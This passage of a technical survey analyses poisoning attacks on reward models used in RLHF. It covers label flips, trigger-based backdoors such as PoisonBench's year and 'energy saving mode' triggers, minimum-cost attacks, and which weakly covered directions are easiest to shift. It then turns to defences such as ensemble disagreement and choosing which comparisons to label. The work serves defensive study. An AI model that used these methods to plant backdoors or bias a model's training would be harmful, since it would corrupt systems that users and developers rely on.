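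This happens easily because the two responses share a prompt, and a network that reads both prompt and response may give them similar hidden states. The cancellation limits a false label's effect on other prompts, but it equally limits what the model can learn from an honest label on such a pair.

Cancellation also occurs when the test responses are too alike, or when the training responses resemble both of them equally. In these made-up figures, the on-topic training comparison concerns the same subject as the test pair and the off-topic one does not:

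| Training comparison | k(y, v) | k(y, v′) | k(y′, v) | k(y′, v′) | Similarity of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Off topic | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Each on-topic response is far closer to the test responses than any off-topic one, but the off-topic comparison is eight times as similar to the test comparison. The similarity of two comparisons depends on whether their pairs of responses differ in the same way. An auditor who looks for suspicious labels only among prompts on the same subject as the test prompt could therefore miss the influential ones.

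### Gradients as features

Suppose the developer trains every parameter ω of the network, starting from ω₀, and the parameters move only a little. The score is then approximately

r(q, y) ≈ r₀(q, y) + g(q, y)ᵀ(ω − ω₀),

where r₀ is the score at the start and g is its gradient with respect to all parameters there. This is a linear reward with features g plus a fixed offset, so a comparison's difference vector is g(q, y) − g(q, y′). The similarity k(y, v) is the dot product of two gradients, which researchers call the neural tangent kernel.

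The gradient has one entry per parameter, so a network usually has far more features than comparisons. *Scalable Exploration for Neural Online Learning to Rank with Perturbed Feedback* (2022), which studies a neural search ranker, assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix over query–document pairs is above some positive λ₀. It argues that this assumption is easily satisfied as long as no two input vectors are parallel.

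Under that assumption, if each response in the reward data appears in only one comparison, the matrix of similarities between comparisons has a smallest eigenvalue of at least 2λ₀. The matrix is therefore invertible, and the network can reproduce any set of gaps. In an unpenalised fit, every comparison has leverage 1, and with one label per comparison the fitted gaps go to infinity, as they do when each response has its own score. The network can fit every part of a label change, so different attacks always give different fits.

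Comparisons are still tied together, to a degree that depends on the size of the eigenvalues relative to the penalty. Suppose that σ² = 1, predictions are near 50%, and the table for 160,000 comparisons has 4,000 eigenvalues of 100 and 156,000 of 0.01. Each large eigenvalue adds about 0.96 to the total leverage and each small one about 0.0025, for a total of about 4,200. On average, a label then determines only 2.6% of its own fitted value, about the same as with 4,096 ordinary features. Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty. How well honest comparisons protect one another in such a network therefore depends on training settings as well as on the data.

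### Features that training reshapes

A toy model with two layers shows what changes when the parameters move far. Let the reward be Σ aⱼbⱼφⱼ, where φⱼ is the j-th input feature and training adjusts both aⱼ and bⱼ. The model can represent the same rewards as a linear one, with weights θⱼ = aⱼbⱼ, but the similarity of two responses is now

k = Σ (aⱼ² + bⱼ²) φⱼφⱼ′.

If every aⱼ and bⱼ starts at 0.1, each feature enters the similarity with a factor of 0.02. Suppose the labels reward detail, and training raises its two parameters to 1 while those for politeness stay at 0.1. The factor for detail is now 2, a hundred times the factor for politeness. Two pairs that differ in detail are now closely linked, although their text and input features have not changed.

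Feature movement also changes how the effects of label flips add up. While the labels pull on a feature with constant strength G, its weight after training time t is 0.01·e^(2Gt). If one attack raises the weight on politeness from 0.01 to 0.074, an attack with twice the pull raises it to about 0.55 in the same time, more than seven times as high. In the linear model, doubling the pull would only double the change. An influence calculation based on the starting features would therefore underestimate the larger attack relative to the smaller one. This toy calculation ignores that the pull weakens as predictions improve, and language models have many more layers and are trained differently, so it illustrates a possible effect without estimating its size.

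### What the convergence theorems assume

Two published theorems show that a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss approaches the true reward as the amount of data grows. They apply to the best-fitting network of a prescribed size, regardless of its initialization, so they don't describe how features move during training. They do show how much coverage the data must provide.

Sun and colleagues study a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) that takes known embeddings as input. Its hidden layers can change but the language model beneath it can't. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the d entries of the embedding, that very lopsided comparisons are rare, and that training ends close to the lowest possible loss. The average error in the predicted win probabilities, measured by a truncated Kullback–Leibler divergence, then shrinks with the number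 of comparisons n in proportion to

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)),

apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network. Here β measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when lopsided comparisons are rarer. The rate depends on d and not on 2d because a single network scores both responses.

This rate is too slow to be useful for large embeddings. With α = 1, β = 2 and 4,096 entries, the exponent is 1/1,025, so halving the bound takes 2^1025 times as much data, compared with about 11 times as much for ten entries. If real embeddings varied in only a few important directions, reward models would presumably learn far faster than the theorem guarantees, but Sun and colleagues do not prove a rate for that case.

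Their theorem needs no explicit coverage condition because it averages the error over the distribution that generated the training comparisons. For reward gaps, the bound holds only on a large subset of the embedding space, and it grows as win probabilities approach 0 or 1. The theorem gives no guarantee for kinds of responses that people rarely compared, where there may be few correct labels to offset a false one.

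A theorem by Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, states its coverage assumption openly. They consider a finite list 𝒜 of possible responses, the same for every prompt, and assume that the reward of each is a smooth function of the prompt. Their comparison graph has one node per response on the list, and each entry of its Laplacian is divided by the number of comparisons N. They require its spectral gap to exceed a positive constant κ. The squared error of the fitted rewards is then at most of order

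(1/κ) · ( √|𝒜| · (log N)² · N^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/N) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the constants also depend on d and β. They point out that a small excess loss does not by itself imply accurate rewards, which is why they need the graph.

So the neural theorem again depends on the comparison graph, which features were supposed to replace. No graph on |𝒜| responses has a normalised gap above 2/(|𝒜| − 1), so the bound grows at least as fast as |𝒜|^1.5. If each response in HH-RLHF is a separate node, the gap is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem suits problems with few actions, such as choosing among ten fixed replies.

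Even there, the theorem also seems to require that the choice of replies to compare does not depend on the prompt, because its assumption pools comparisons over prompts. If people compare replies 1 and 2 only for medical prompts, and replies 2 and 3 only for legal ones, the pooled graph is connected, but there are no data on how reply 3 ranks for medical prompts. The connectivity degree, which Pukdee and colleagues estimate for small networks, accounts for such gaps and needs no fixed list.

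The two theorems place different conditions on the labels. Sun and colleagues want few comparisons with a near-certain winner, because a logistic fit estimates very large reward gaps poorly. Luo and colleagues get a faster rate if the best response beats each rival by a clear margin on most prompts, because the best response can then be identified despite larger errors in the estimated rewards. Labels with win probabilities of around 80% would satisfy both.

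Simulations by Luo and colleagues support the second point. They trained networks on 16,384 comparisons with ten-dimensional prompts. For 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the win probabilities with values between 0.4 and 0.6. More ambiguous labels led to worse choices. But there were only two possible responses, so the comparison graph was a single edge and the coverage condition held automatically. The experiments therefore do not test what happens when coverage is poor. They also concern honest uncertainty, not tampering.

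### The cost of an attack when embeddings move

For frozen embeddings, Kusaka and colleagues find the smallest label change that leaves Xᵀδ the same. They also consider an embedding with trainable parameters, where several different rewards may fit the labels equally well. Which one the developer gets then depends on the starting point and the training algorithm. They therefore count an attack as successful if the target reward is one of the best fits, even if training might end at another.

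They first show that the minimum cost is no higher than it would be if the embedding were fixed at the one the target reward uses. Other embeddings may produce the same target gaps on the training data, and the attacker can choose whichever makes the constraint easiest to meet.

In the worst case for the developer, the embedding has only one useful direction, the target reward itself. Let g be the vector of target gaps on the training comparisons, y⁰ the honest win shares and yᴬ the shares after some attack that reaches the target. The d equations then shrink to one:

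gᵀδ = gᵀ(yᴬ − y⁰).

This equation comes from the head. Scaling up all of its weights scales up every gap, and at the best fit no such scaling can improve the likelihood. The attacker meets the single equation most cheaply by changing the labels with the largest target gaps first. (The last line of the published proof reverses the inequality between the two costs, but the steps before it support the theorem as stated.)

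In the three-prompt example, suppose people judge each pair 100 times and split evenly, and the target weights are 0.4 on detail and 0.2 on politeness. With the two features fixed, the smallest attack takes about 24 flips. The one-equation version takes about 23, all at the second prompt, where the target gap is largest. The reduction is small because only one equation disappears. It could be much larger with thousands of features.

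Kusaka and colleagues call this worst case too conservative for judging real attacks. Training may end at a different solution, optimisation is imperfect, and an embedding with only the target direction may not exist. A more basic problem is that the derivation checks only that the head is optimal for the chosen embedding. After the 23 flips, the records are 50, 73 and 50 wins out of 100. A network that can change its features would fit these records better with gaps of 0, 0.99 and 0, which match them exactly, than with the target's gaps of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. If the hidden layers are also trained, the labels must satisfy conditions for those layers as well as for the head.

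The one-equation cost is still a valid lower bound, since any best fit must satisfy the scaling condition. But the first result, that moving embeddings never raise the cost, holds only if the embedding stays fixed after the attacker chooses it. A flexible network may be harder to steer to one exact reward, because it fits the corrupted records more closely instead of spreading their influence along a few fixed features.

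### A test on language models

Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on three language models, training every layer with direct preference optimisation for three epochs. They started with the RLHFPoison attack, which here flipped 5% of the labels to lengthen the models' answers. They then reduced the number of flips with the linear program and rounding, treating the embeddings from before training as if they were fixed.

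The table shows how much longer the average answer became, relative to the same model trained on honest labels, with standard errors.

| Data and model | Comparisons per feature | Fewer flips | Longer answers, full attack | Longer answers, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% ± 2 | 27% ± 2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% ± 36 | 87% ± 5 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% ± 55 | 127% ± 15 |
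| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% ± 1 | 40% ± 1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% ± 2 | 29% ± 1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% ± 1 | 37% ± 1 |

The reduction in flipped labels grows steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the fixed-feature theory predicts. On HH-RLHF, the full attack flips about 8,000 labels, and the reduced attack on Phi-3.5-mini flips about 5,600. There was no reduction on a third data set, Social-Reasoning-RLHF. It has 3,820 comparisons, and Kusaka and colleagues set aside 20% for testing, so even Phi-3.5-mini, with 3,072 features, had slightly more features than training comparisons.

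The effect on the answers is less consistent. On HH-RLHF, the reduced attack lengthened answers less than the full attack in all three models. The difference is within one standard error for the two Llama models, but for Phi-3.5-mini the effect was half as large with only 30% fewer flips. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reduced attack nearly matched the full one for Phi-3.5-mini, equalled it for Llama-2-7b and clearly exceeded it for Llama-2-13b. If the features had stayed fixed and rounding had done no harm, the two attacks in each pair would have produced the same model.

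The test therefore shows that flips chosen from frozen embeddings can keep much of their effect after full training, but it doesn't establish that the linear program is responsible. Removing the same number of flips at random from the original attack might also keep most of the effect on answer length, and Kusaka and colleagues do not report that control. Length is also only one aspect of the target reward, so the results cannot show whether the reduced attack reproduced the rest.

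Direct preference optimisation adds another mismatch, because the linear program assumes that the reward is a linear function of one embedding. The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model, which is a sum over all the tokens of the response.

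### Does influence predict retraining?

For a single flipped label, the corresponding question is whether an influence score computed with fixed features predicts the flip's effect when the developer retrains the whole reward model. A direct test would flip chosen labels and retrain every layer from the same starting point with several random seeds. It would then compare the changes in score gaps with the predictions, but the closest evidence is indirect.

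*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or removing the data. It also describes Infusion, a method that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples for a targeted attack. Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in vision models, and its effects in transformers and language models shrank with longer training. None of this work is specific to reward models, but reward models get their features from the same kind of network.

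One study, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), does concern reward models. It uses influence estimates to filter noisy human preferences and finds the approach promising. It also tests plain gradient similarity, which leaves out H⁻¹, and finds it better at identifying helpful training examples but possibly worse at identifying harmful ones. Since poisoned labels are harmful examples, this weakly supports keeping H⁻¹ when searching for them. The study used a single small data set because of the computing cost.

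Influence may also be spread across too many examples for any ranking of them to help. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* reports a 2026 finding that sycophancy is diffused across a preference data set, so a filter based on probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) cannot remove it without discarding much of the data. Min and colleagues could detect sycophantic labels because they had planted them in a known 4% of comparisons. When a bias arises from thousands of slightly similar comparisons, each with a small effect, there is no short list of labels to inspect.

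Predicted and actual effects may disagree partly because of when the gradients are taken. A prediction from gradients at the start of training has to cover the whole path that the network follows, while one from gradients at the end only has to cover how the finished fit would shift. The latter is easier for one label among 160,000, provided that retraining leads back to nearly the same solution. With thousands of coordinated flips the solution may change, so neither set of gradients is then reliable.

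## Which prompt–response regions are weakly constrained and easy to shift

A developer can use the information matrix H to look for vulnerable score gaps before any attack. This takes two calculations, because a gap can be very uncertain and still be impossible to move by flipping labels. Except where a source is cited, the calculations below follow from the definitions and are not published theorems about reward models.

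Let z be the difference vector of two responses whose order matters, such as a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt. With plenty of data, the variance of the fitted gap between them is about

zᵀH⁻¹z,

and its square root is the standard error of the gap. A gap with a large standard error is weakly constrained. How easily an attacker can shift it depends on the individual labels. By the one-flip formula, flipping comparison i moves the gap by about cᵢ = zᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. An attacker with k flips does best by choosing the k largest effects among the labels that currently go the other way.

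The two quantities are related. H is the sum of wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ over the comparisons, where wᵢ is p(1 − p) for comparison i, so

Σ wᵢcᵢ² = zᵀH⁻¹z.

If the comparisons are close to even, each wᵢ is about 1/4 and the squared effects of all possible flips add up to four times the variance. To first order, k flips can then move the gap by at most 2√k standard errors. A few flips therefore can't shift the gap much when the variance is small, and they won't necessarily do so when it is large.

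Two gaps with the same variance can also differ in how far one flipped label moves them. Suppose 1,000 evenly split comparisons each differ by one point of detail. The variance of the weight on detail is then 0.004, and one flip moves the weight by 0.004. If instead 250 comparisons each differ by two points, the variance is the same, but one flip moves the weight by 0.008 because the same information comes from fewer labels.

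### No coverage and thin coverage

A direction of feature space is uncovered if the feature difference x of every training comparison has no component along it. Flipping labels cannot change a linear reward's weight in such a direction, because each flip changes the gradient by a multiple of x. The weight keeps its starting value or, if there is a penalty, takes the value that minimises it. The penalty that Yang and colleagues use for direct preference optimisation (DPO) pulls the parameters towards those of the original policy, so the trained policy keeps its original behaviour in uncovered directions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization* makes a related assumption. Its bounds apply only to the subspace in which training moves the parameters, and they grow as the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance on that subspace shrinks.

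An attacker can flip the labels of the few honest comparisons that cover a weakly constrained direction. The table shows how three flips or three inserted comparisons, all favouring the same side, change the weight on a feature. The two responses in each comparison differ by one point on that feature, and the honest labels are evenly split.

| Honest comparisons | Standard error | Shift from three flips | Shift from three insertions |
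|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The value in the first row is finite only with a penalty, so it is calculated with a Gaussian prior with variance 100. Using that prior in the other rows would change them by less than 0.01. With ten comparisons, three flips turn a 5–5 record into 8–2. The exact shift is ln 4, or 1.39, and the linear formula gives 1.2. With 1,000 comparisons, the same three flips turn a 500–500 record into 503–497.

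Collecting 100 times as many comparisons reduces the standard error by a factor of 10 and the effect of three flipped labels by a factor of more than 100. With 1,000 comparisons, moving the weight by 1.39 would still require flipping 30% of the labels, which is now 300 flips. Greater coverage therefore protects against an attacker who can flip a fixed number of labels, but not against one who can flip a fixed share of them.

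Insertions shift the model most easily along uncovered directions, because no honest label opposes them there. Yang and colleagues summarise the theory of Nika and colleagues as showing that the number of insertions an attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the honest data set. It grows because honest comparisons disagree with the attacker's target. If the target differs from the honest fit only along an uncovered direction, no honest comparisons disagree with it, and the number of insertions needed depends on the penalty instead.

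With real embeddings, there is a continuous range between the two cases. Suppose 1,000 evenly split comparisons differ by a small amount ε in some attribute that is unrelated to the other features. With the same prior, one flip moves the gap of a test pair that differs by a full point by

ε / (250ε² + 0.01).

The effect of each flip is 0.004 when ε is 1, 0.04 when it is 0.1, 0.29 when it is 0.01 and 0.10 when it is 0.001. As ε shrinks, the responses in each pair become more alike and each flip has a larger effect, until the prior outweighs the labels and the effect falls towards zero.

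In their language model experiments, Kusaka and colleagues found that the difference vectors of the frozen embeddings spanned the feature space, so no direction was uncovered, though some may have had very little coverage. When the developer trains the whole network, there are usually more gradient features than comparisons, which leaves some directions uncovered.

### Prompts outside the training domain

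How well the training data constrain a score gap depends on whether the two responses differ in ways that the training pairs also differ, so a prompt unlike anything in the data can still have well-constrained gaps. For example, if the training data contain many comparisons of responses that differ in detail, the gap is well determined for a new prompt whose two responses differ only in detail. The model may still be wrong to assume that detail has the same value for that prompt.

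For the same reason, poisoned labels can change a model's behaviour on prompts that no one labelled. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) show this in *PoisonBench*, a benchmark for poisoned preference data. They added a line giving the current year to every training prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for the clean 97% of the data and 2024 or 2025 for the poisoned 3%. After training with DPO, they used a separate reward model to measure how helpful the answers were on prompts with other years.

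| Year in the prompt | Role in training | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2023 | clean | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2025 | poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | none | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | none | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models treated 2026 and 2027 almost like the poisoned years and 2020 like the clean ones. No training comparison mentioned 2027, but the models had apparently learned a feature that separates later years from earlier ones, and the poisoned comparisons determined how they responded to it. In a similar test with software version numbers, the effect faded somewhat with distance. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness fell from about 63 to 50 for the first poisoned version but only to 56 for the most distant untrained one.

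An auditor who looks for weak spots by listing topics missing from the data would overlook some vulnerable prompts and flag some safe ones. Calculating zᵀH⁻¹z for pairs of responses to new prompts is a better test, provided the features stay close to those used in the calculation.

### Attributes that rarely differ within a pair

The two responses in a pair often come from the same language model, so they tend to share a language, a format and a tone. An attribute can therefore be common in the data even though few pairs differ in it. Mentions of particular names are an extreme case, and Fu and colleagues count them for the four names they use as targets.

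In HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, Starbucks appears 38 times in preferred responses and 32 times in rejected ones. If each mention belongs to a separate pair and the other features balance out, Starbucks has 38 wins and 32 losses. Flipping 20 of the losses (0.012% of the training pairs) changes its record to 58 wins and 12 losses and raises the weight on mentioning Starbucks by 1.40. The table gives this estimate for each of the four names, next to the results of the benchmark's own attack.

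| Name | Mentions in preferred responses | Mentions in rejected responses | Estimated shift from 20 flips | Measured rise in mentions after poisoning 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | 38 | 32 | 1.40 | 34 points |
| Tesla | 56 | 53 | 0.78 | 16 points |
| Immigration | 122 | 152 | 0.29 | 35 points |
| Trump | 278 | 325 | 0.13 | 31 points |

In that attack, Fu and colleagues added a short trigger sentence to the prompts and had a language model rewrite preferred responses to include the name, without flipping any labels. The last column is the rise in the share of answers that mention the name when the trigger is present, averaged over the 22 language models they tested.

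The measured rise does not follow the estimated one. Tesla has far fewer honest mentions than Trump but was harder to promote. This is only weak evidence against the role of coverage, because the attack used about 4,800 poisoned pairs, 8 to 69 times the number of honest mentions. At that dose, the honest comparisons could hardly have limited the shift for any of the names. A test of coverage would need to use only a few dozen poisoned pairs and compare many names.

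The benchmark's second attack targets individual qualities of the responses. Fu and colleagues chose 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback in which the responses were about equally good overall but one was much worse on a single quality. They labeled the worse one as preferred and added the trigger to the prompt. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by an average of 43 points across the 22 models, instruction-following by 37, truthfulness by 12 and honesty by 5.

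The attacks tended to do more damage to qualities on which the preferred response had a larger average lead in the clean data. Those leads were 1.26 points for helpfulness, 1.16 for instruction-following, 0.96 for honesty and 0.86 for truthfulness. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if attributes that differ little within pairs were the easiest to shift. However, an attribute can vary a great deal within pairs and still have a small average lead, if it favours neither side. The scores for the four qualities may also have different ranges, and the poisoned pairs differed in length. The helpfulness attack promoted responses averaging 163 words over ones averaging 230, while the truthfulness attack promoted longer responses. Coverage depends on how much each quality varies within pairs, which Fu and colleagues do not report.

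Formatting may be a better example of a weakly covered attribute. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that a few examples favouring lists, bold text, links or emojis were enough to bias a model after training. That fits the theory, since two answers to the same prompt from the same model would often use the same format.

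### Extremes of length and quality

The variance zᵀH⁻¹z grows with the square of the length of z. If z is ten times as long for one test pair as for another in the same direction, the first pair's gap has a hundred times the variance, and each flip moves it ten times as far. Pairs with a very long z are therefore weakly constrained even in directions that the training data cover well.

In UltraFeedback, the preferred responses average 222 words and the rejected ones 169. Suppose a linear reward includes length as a feature, and a flipped label changes the weight on length enough to alter the reward gap of a typical pair by 0.01. The reward gap of a pair whose lengths differ by ten times as many words then changes by 0.1. Reinforcement learning optimizes for high reward, so it can push a language model into this range of lengths even though it contains few training answers.

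RLHFPoison, the attack that Kusaka and colleagues used, made answers much longer by flipping 5% of the labels, which shows that length is easy to shift. There is no matching experiment in which the range of lengths in the honest data changes, so the results don't show whether length is easy to shift because that data has few very short or very long answers.

Quality has a similar problem because of how developers build pairs. For UltraFeedback, Fu and colleagues follow the common practice of pairing the best-scoring response to each prompt, as the preferred one, with a random other response, as the rejected one. No comparison involves two poor responses, and two excellent responses are compared only if the random choice happens to be another good one. Late in training, a language model mostly produces good answers, and its reward depends on the small differences between them. If those differences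 lie in directions such as tone, which good-against-bad comparisons cover only incidentally, a few labels can decide which excellent answer scores higher.

Far from the training data, a neural network's score also depends on its starting weights and architecture, and a linear calculation based on training features may not predict how the network behaves there.

### Regions with one-sided labels

A region can have many comparisons and still provide little information if one kind of response nearly always wins. For example, 1,000 comparisons that split 990–10 provide about as much information as 40 evenly split ones, because each outcome is nearly certain. Flipping three of the 990 wins lowers the estimated score gap from 4.60 to 4.33, a shift of 0.27. The same three flips would shift the gap by only 0.012 if the 1,000 comparisons were evenly split.

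Synthetic data can be even more one-sided. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a developer draws the preferred responses from one generator and the rejected ones independently from another, the Bradley–Terry score of a response is

r(q, y) = log( p₊(y given q) / p₋(y given q) ),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and the bad generator produce it. If the bad generator never produces a certain kind of response, the score of that kind is infinite.

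Suppose 1,000 pairs contain a style that only the good generator uses, and the response with that style wins every time. With a Gaussian prior of variance 100, the style's fitted weight is about 9.3. Flipping a single label lowers it to about 6.8, even though the region looks very well covered by a simple count of pairs.

The style still wins easily, but the flip reverses its ranking against any competing attribute whose weight is between 6.8 and 9.3. An auditor who knew that the style should always win could find the flip immediately.

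Safety data may be weakly constrained because annotators probably agree on most comparisons between a refusal and a dangerous answer. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), safety alignment was the most vulnerable setting tested. Flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for the attack to succeed nearly 100% of the time against a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. In many other settings, including simulated control tasks and recommendations, similar success required flipping between 1% and 10%. One-sided labels would explain the difference, but so would a small number of comparisons near the target. Distinguishing these explanations would require the distribution of predicted win probabilities around the targets.

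### Rare triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Rando and Tramèr developed an early backdoor attack on preference data in 2023. According to Entezami and Naseh, malicious annotators in this attack add a trigger to the end of a prompt and reverse the label on the two responses.

Like any prompt-only feature, the trigger by itself does not affect the score gaps of a linear reward. The attacker needs a feature that combines the trigger with a property of the response, such as "the trigger is present and the answer is harmful". If no honest prompt contains the trigger, the honest data do not cover this feature's direction, and flipping existing labels cannot shift the reward along it. The attacker has to change prompts or add comparisons, and no honest comparison then counters the poisoned ones.

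The trigger experiments of Fu and colleagues support part of this account. They again tried to make models mention Tesla, with 3% of the comparisons poisoned. Phrases out of place in a user's question worked far better as triggers than ordinary ones. With "energy saving mode" as the trigger, mentions rose by 94 percentage points in Llama-3-8b and by almost 100 in Qwen-1.5-14b. With "please", they rose by 7 and 3 points. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones, as one would expect if the attack had moved a separate direction.

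Thin coverage alone does not explain why "please" failed as a trigger. Tesla appears only 109 times in the training responses of HH-RLHF, so honest comparisons that combine "please" with Tesla must also be very rare. A likelier explanation is that an odd phrase changes the network's hidden state more than a common word does, which gives the poisoned comparisons a larger component along the combined feature, so each one moves the weight further. Fu and colleagues count how often the names occur in the data, but not the triggers, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

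They also varied the poisoned share between 0.01% and 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of the target name rises in a straight line with that share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can greatly change a model. Their fitted lines suggest something different. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, the line is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency and r the poisoned share. At a share of 0.01%, about 16 comparisons, f rises by a factor of only 1.01. At 3% it rises by a factor of 74, to about 4.5%, close to the rise measured in the main experiment. So the attack does almost nothing at low doses and then accelerates, as the toy two-layer network does when the pull on a feature doubles. The line cannot hold everywhere, since the one for Trump in the same model predicts a frequency above 100% at a share of 3%.

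The experiment uses a single data set, so it does not show whether the effect depends on the share or the number of poisoned comparisons. The linear theory predicts that the number matters for an uncovered direction, because honest comparisons elsewhere do not counteract the change. Repeating the experiment with the same poisoned comparisons and different amounts of honest data would test this.

Training on the same poisoned prompts, responses and labels had very different effects on different models. Averaged over the four names, mentions rose by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9b. Training Yi-1.5-9b for five epochs instead of one raised its mentions by less than 10 points. Counting comparisons in the text would therefore give all the models the same vulnerability, so the difference must come from each network's initial features or from how it learns.

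### Attacks on a chosen topic or answer

Entezami and Naseh study an attack in which a compromised training platform finds the comparisons on a certain topic, in their case hate speech, and flips their labels. They collected 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, and a classifier marked 25% of them, about 1,550, as containing hate speech. They flipped a quarter, half, three quarters or all of these labels and trained two small reward models on the result.

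| Share of hate-speech labels flipped | Share of all labels flipped | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

This region was not thinly covered, and the attack needed many flips to lower accuracy much. If a quarter of the test pairs also concern hate speech and the clean model is equally accurate on all topics, reversing every preference on that topic and leaving the rest unchanged would lower accuracy by roughly 8 points. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points for DistilBERT but by only 3.3 for GPT-2, so honest comparisons on other topics may have partly protected GPT-2.

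Overall accuracy is also a poor way to detect poisoning. GPT-2 lost only about one point when a quarter of the topic's labels were flipped. Yet Entezami and Naseh report that even this level of manipulation, with DistilBERT as the reward model, visibly changed the language models they trained on its scores. They note that a different proportion of topic-related comparisons might change the results, and leave that question to future work. Varying the proportion while keeping the number of flips constant would be the most direct test of the table with ten and 1,000 comparisons.

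Wu and colleagues study an attacker who targets an answer instead of a topic, and wants the reward model to score it at least as high as other outcomes drawn from the data. One family of attacks ranks comparisons by their distance from the target in input, embedding or reward, and flips the labels of the nearest ones. These attacks often did as well as a gradient-based method that optimises the flips, and sometimes much better.

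In a linear model, the most influential comparison need not be close to the target, so it is surprising that ranking comparisons by distance can beat the gradient-based attack. Reward networks may generalise more locally than linear models do. The gradient-based attack may also be far from the best possible one, because it works in a low-dimensional embedding to keep the calculation manageable, and the loss of a neural network has many local optima.

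We cannot tell from the 0.3% rate how well the honest data covered the target. If there are only a few hundred comparisons nearby and the attacker flips most of them, the target is in a sparsely covered region, where a small total number of flipped labels is enough. If there are tens of thousands nearby, the same rate would mean that something other than local label counts makes the model vulnerable. We can use distance from the target to find nearby comparisons, but not to measure how strongly they constrain the gap.

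The attack may also raise the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, an offset that would not change the language model's answers. In the general form of the problem, the target competes with outcomes from the whole data set. If those include answers to other prompts, such an offset could account for part of the target's rise. Wu and colleagues trained language models on a poisoned reward for the safety task and found a significant effect on their behaviour, so an offset cannot explain the whole rise there.

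### Disagreement between reward models

Calculating zᵀH⁻¹z for a large network requires approximations that may be poor. Disagreement among reward models is a sign of weak constraint that takes less computation to find. A developer trains several models and looks for pairs of responses on which their score gaps differ.

Disagreement between reward models reveals different weaknesses depending on how the models differ. If they train on the same comparisons from different random starting weights, linear reward models end up with the same weights in every covered direction, whether it has ten comparisons or 1,000. They disagree only in uncovered directions, where each keeps its starting value. Detecting thin coverage requires training each model on a different random sample of the comparisons. The resulting weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.63 with ten evenly split comparisons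 and about 0.063 with 1,000. A penalty that pulls every model towards the same value hides both weaknesses, because it reduces disagreement where comparisons are few or missing.

An attack can make the models agree. After three flips turn a 5–5 record into 8–2, about 97% of models trained on resampled comparisons would favour the attacker's side, up from half. Disagreement therefore helps to find vulnerable gaps in data that a developer trusts, but low disagreement in data from unknown annotators is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with them. Models that share an embedding will also agree about any two responses that it doesn't distinguish.

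Reward models with similar test accuracy can still score texts differently. Entezami and Naseh's two clean reward models have accuracies of 65.7% and 66.7%, but their rewards on a separate set of 1,284 texts have noticeably different distributions. This difference does not by itself show that score gaps are weakly constrained, because two reward models can differ by a prompt-only offset or a constant factor and still rank every pair of responses to the same prompt in the same way. A better test is to compare the models' score gaps for such pairs after adjusting for scale.

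## Choosing and weighting comparisons to protect weak directions

A developer who has found a weakly constrained direction can protect it by collecting more comparisons that cover it, or by limiting how far any one comparison can move the fit. Collecting more comparisons means adding edges across the sparse cut in a comparison graph or, with features, labelling pairs of responses that differ along the weak direction. Uncited calculations below follow from the definitions and are not published theorems about reward models.

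### Which pair to label next

Adding a comparison with difference vector x multiplies the determinant of the design covariance by

1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it measures coverage over all directions together. Adding a comparison multiplies it by one plus the variance of that pair's estimated score gap, so the pair that raises it most is the one whose gap the data constrain least. In the barbell graph with 100 items, a comparison between the halves more than doubles the determinant (computed with one item's score fixed at zero), because the effective resistance between the two items is 1.08. A comparison within one half raises it by only 4%. In the three-prompt example, another label on an existing pair raises the determinant from 3 to 5. A pair that trades one point of detail for one point of politeness raises it to 9 and raises the smallest eigenvalue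 from 1 to 3.

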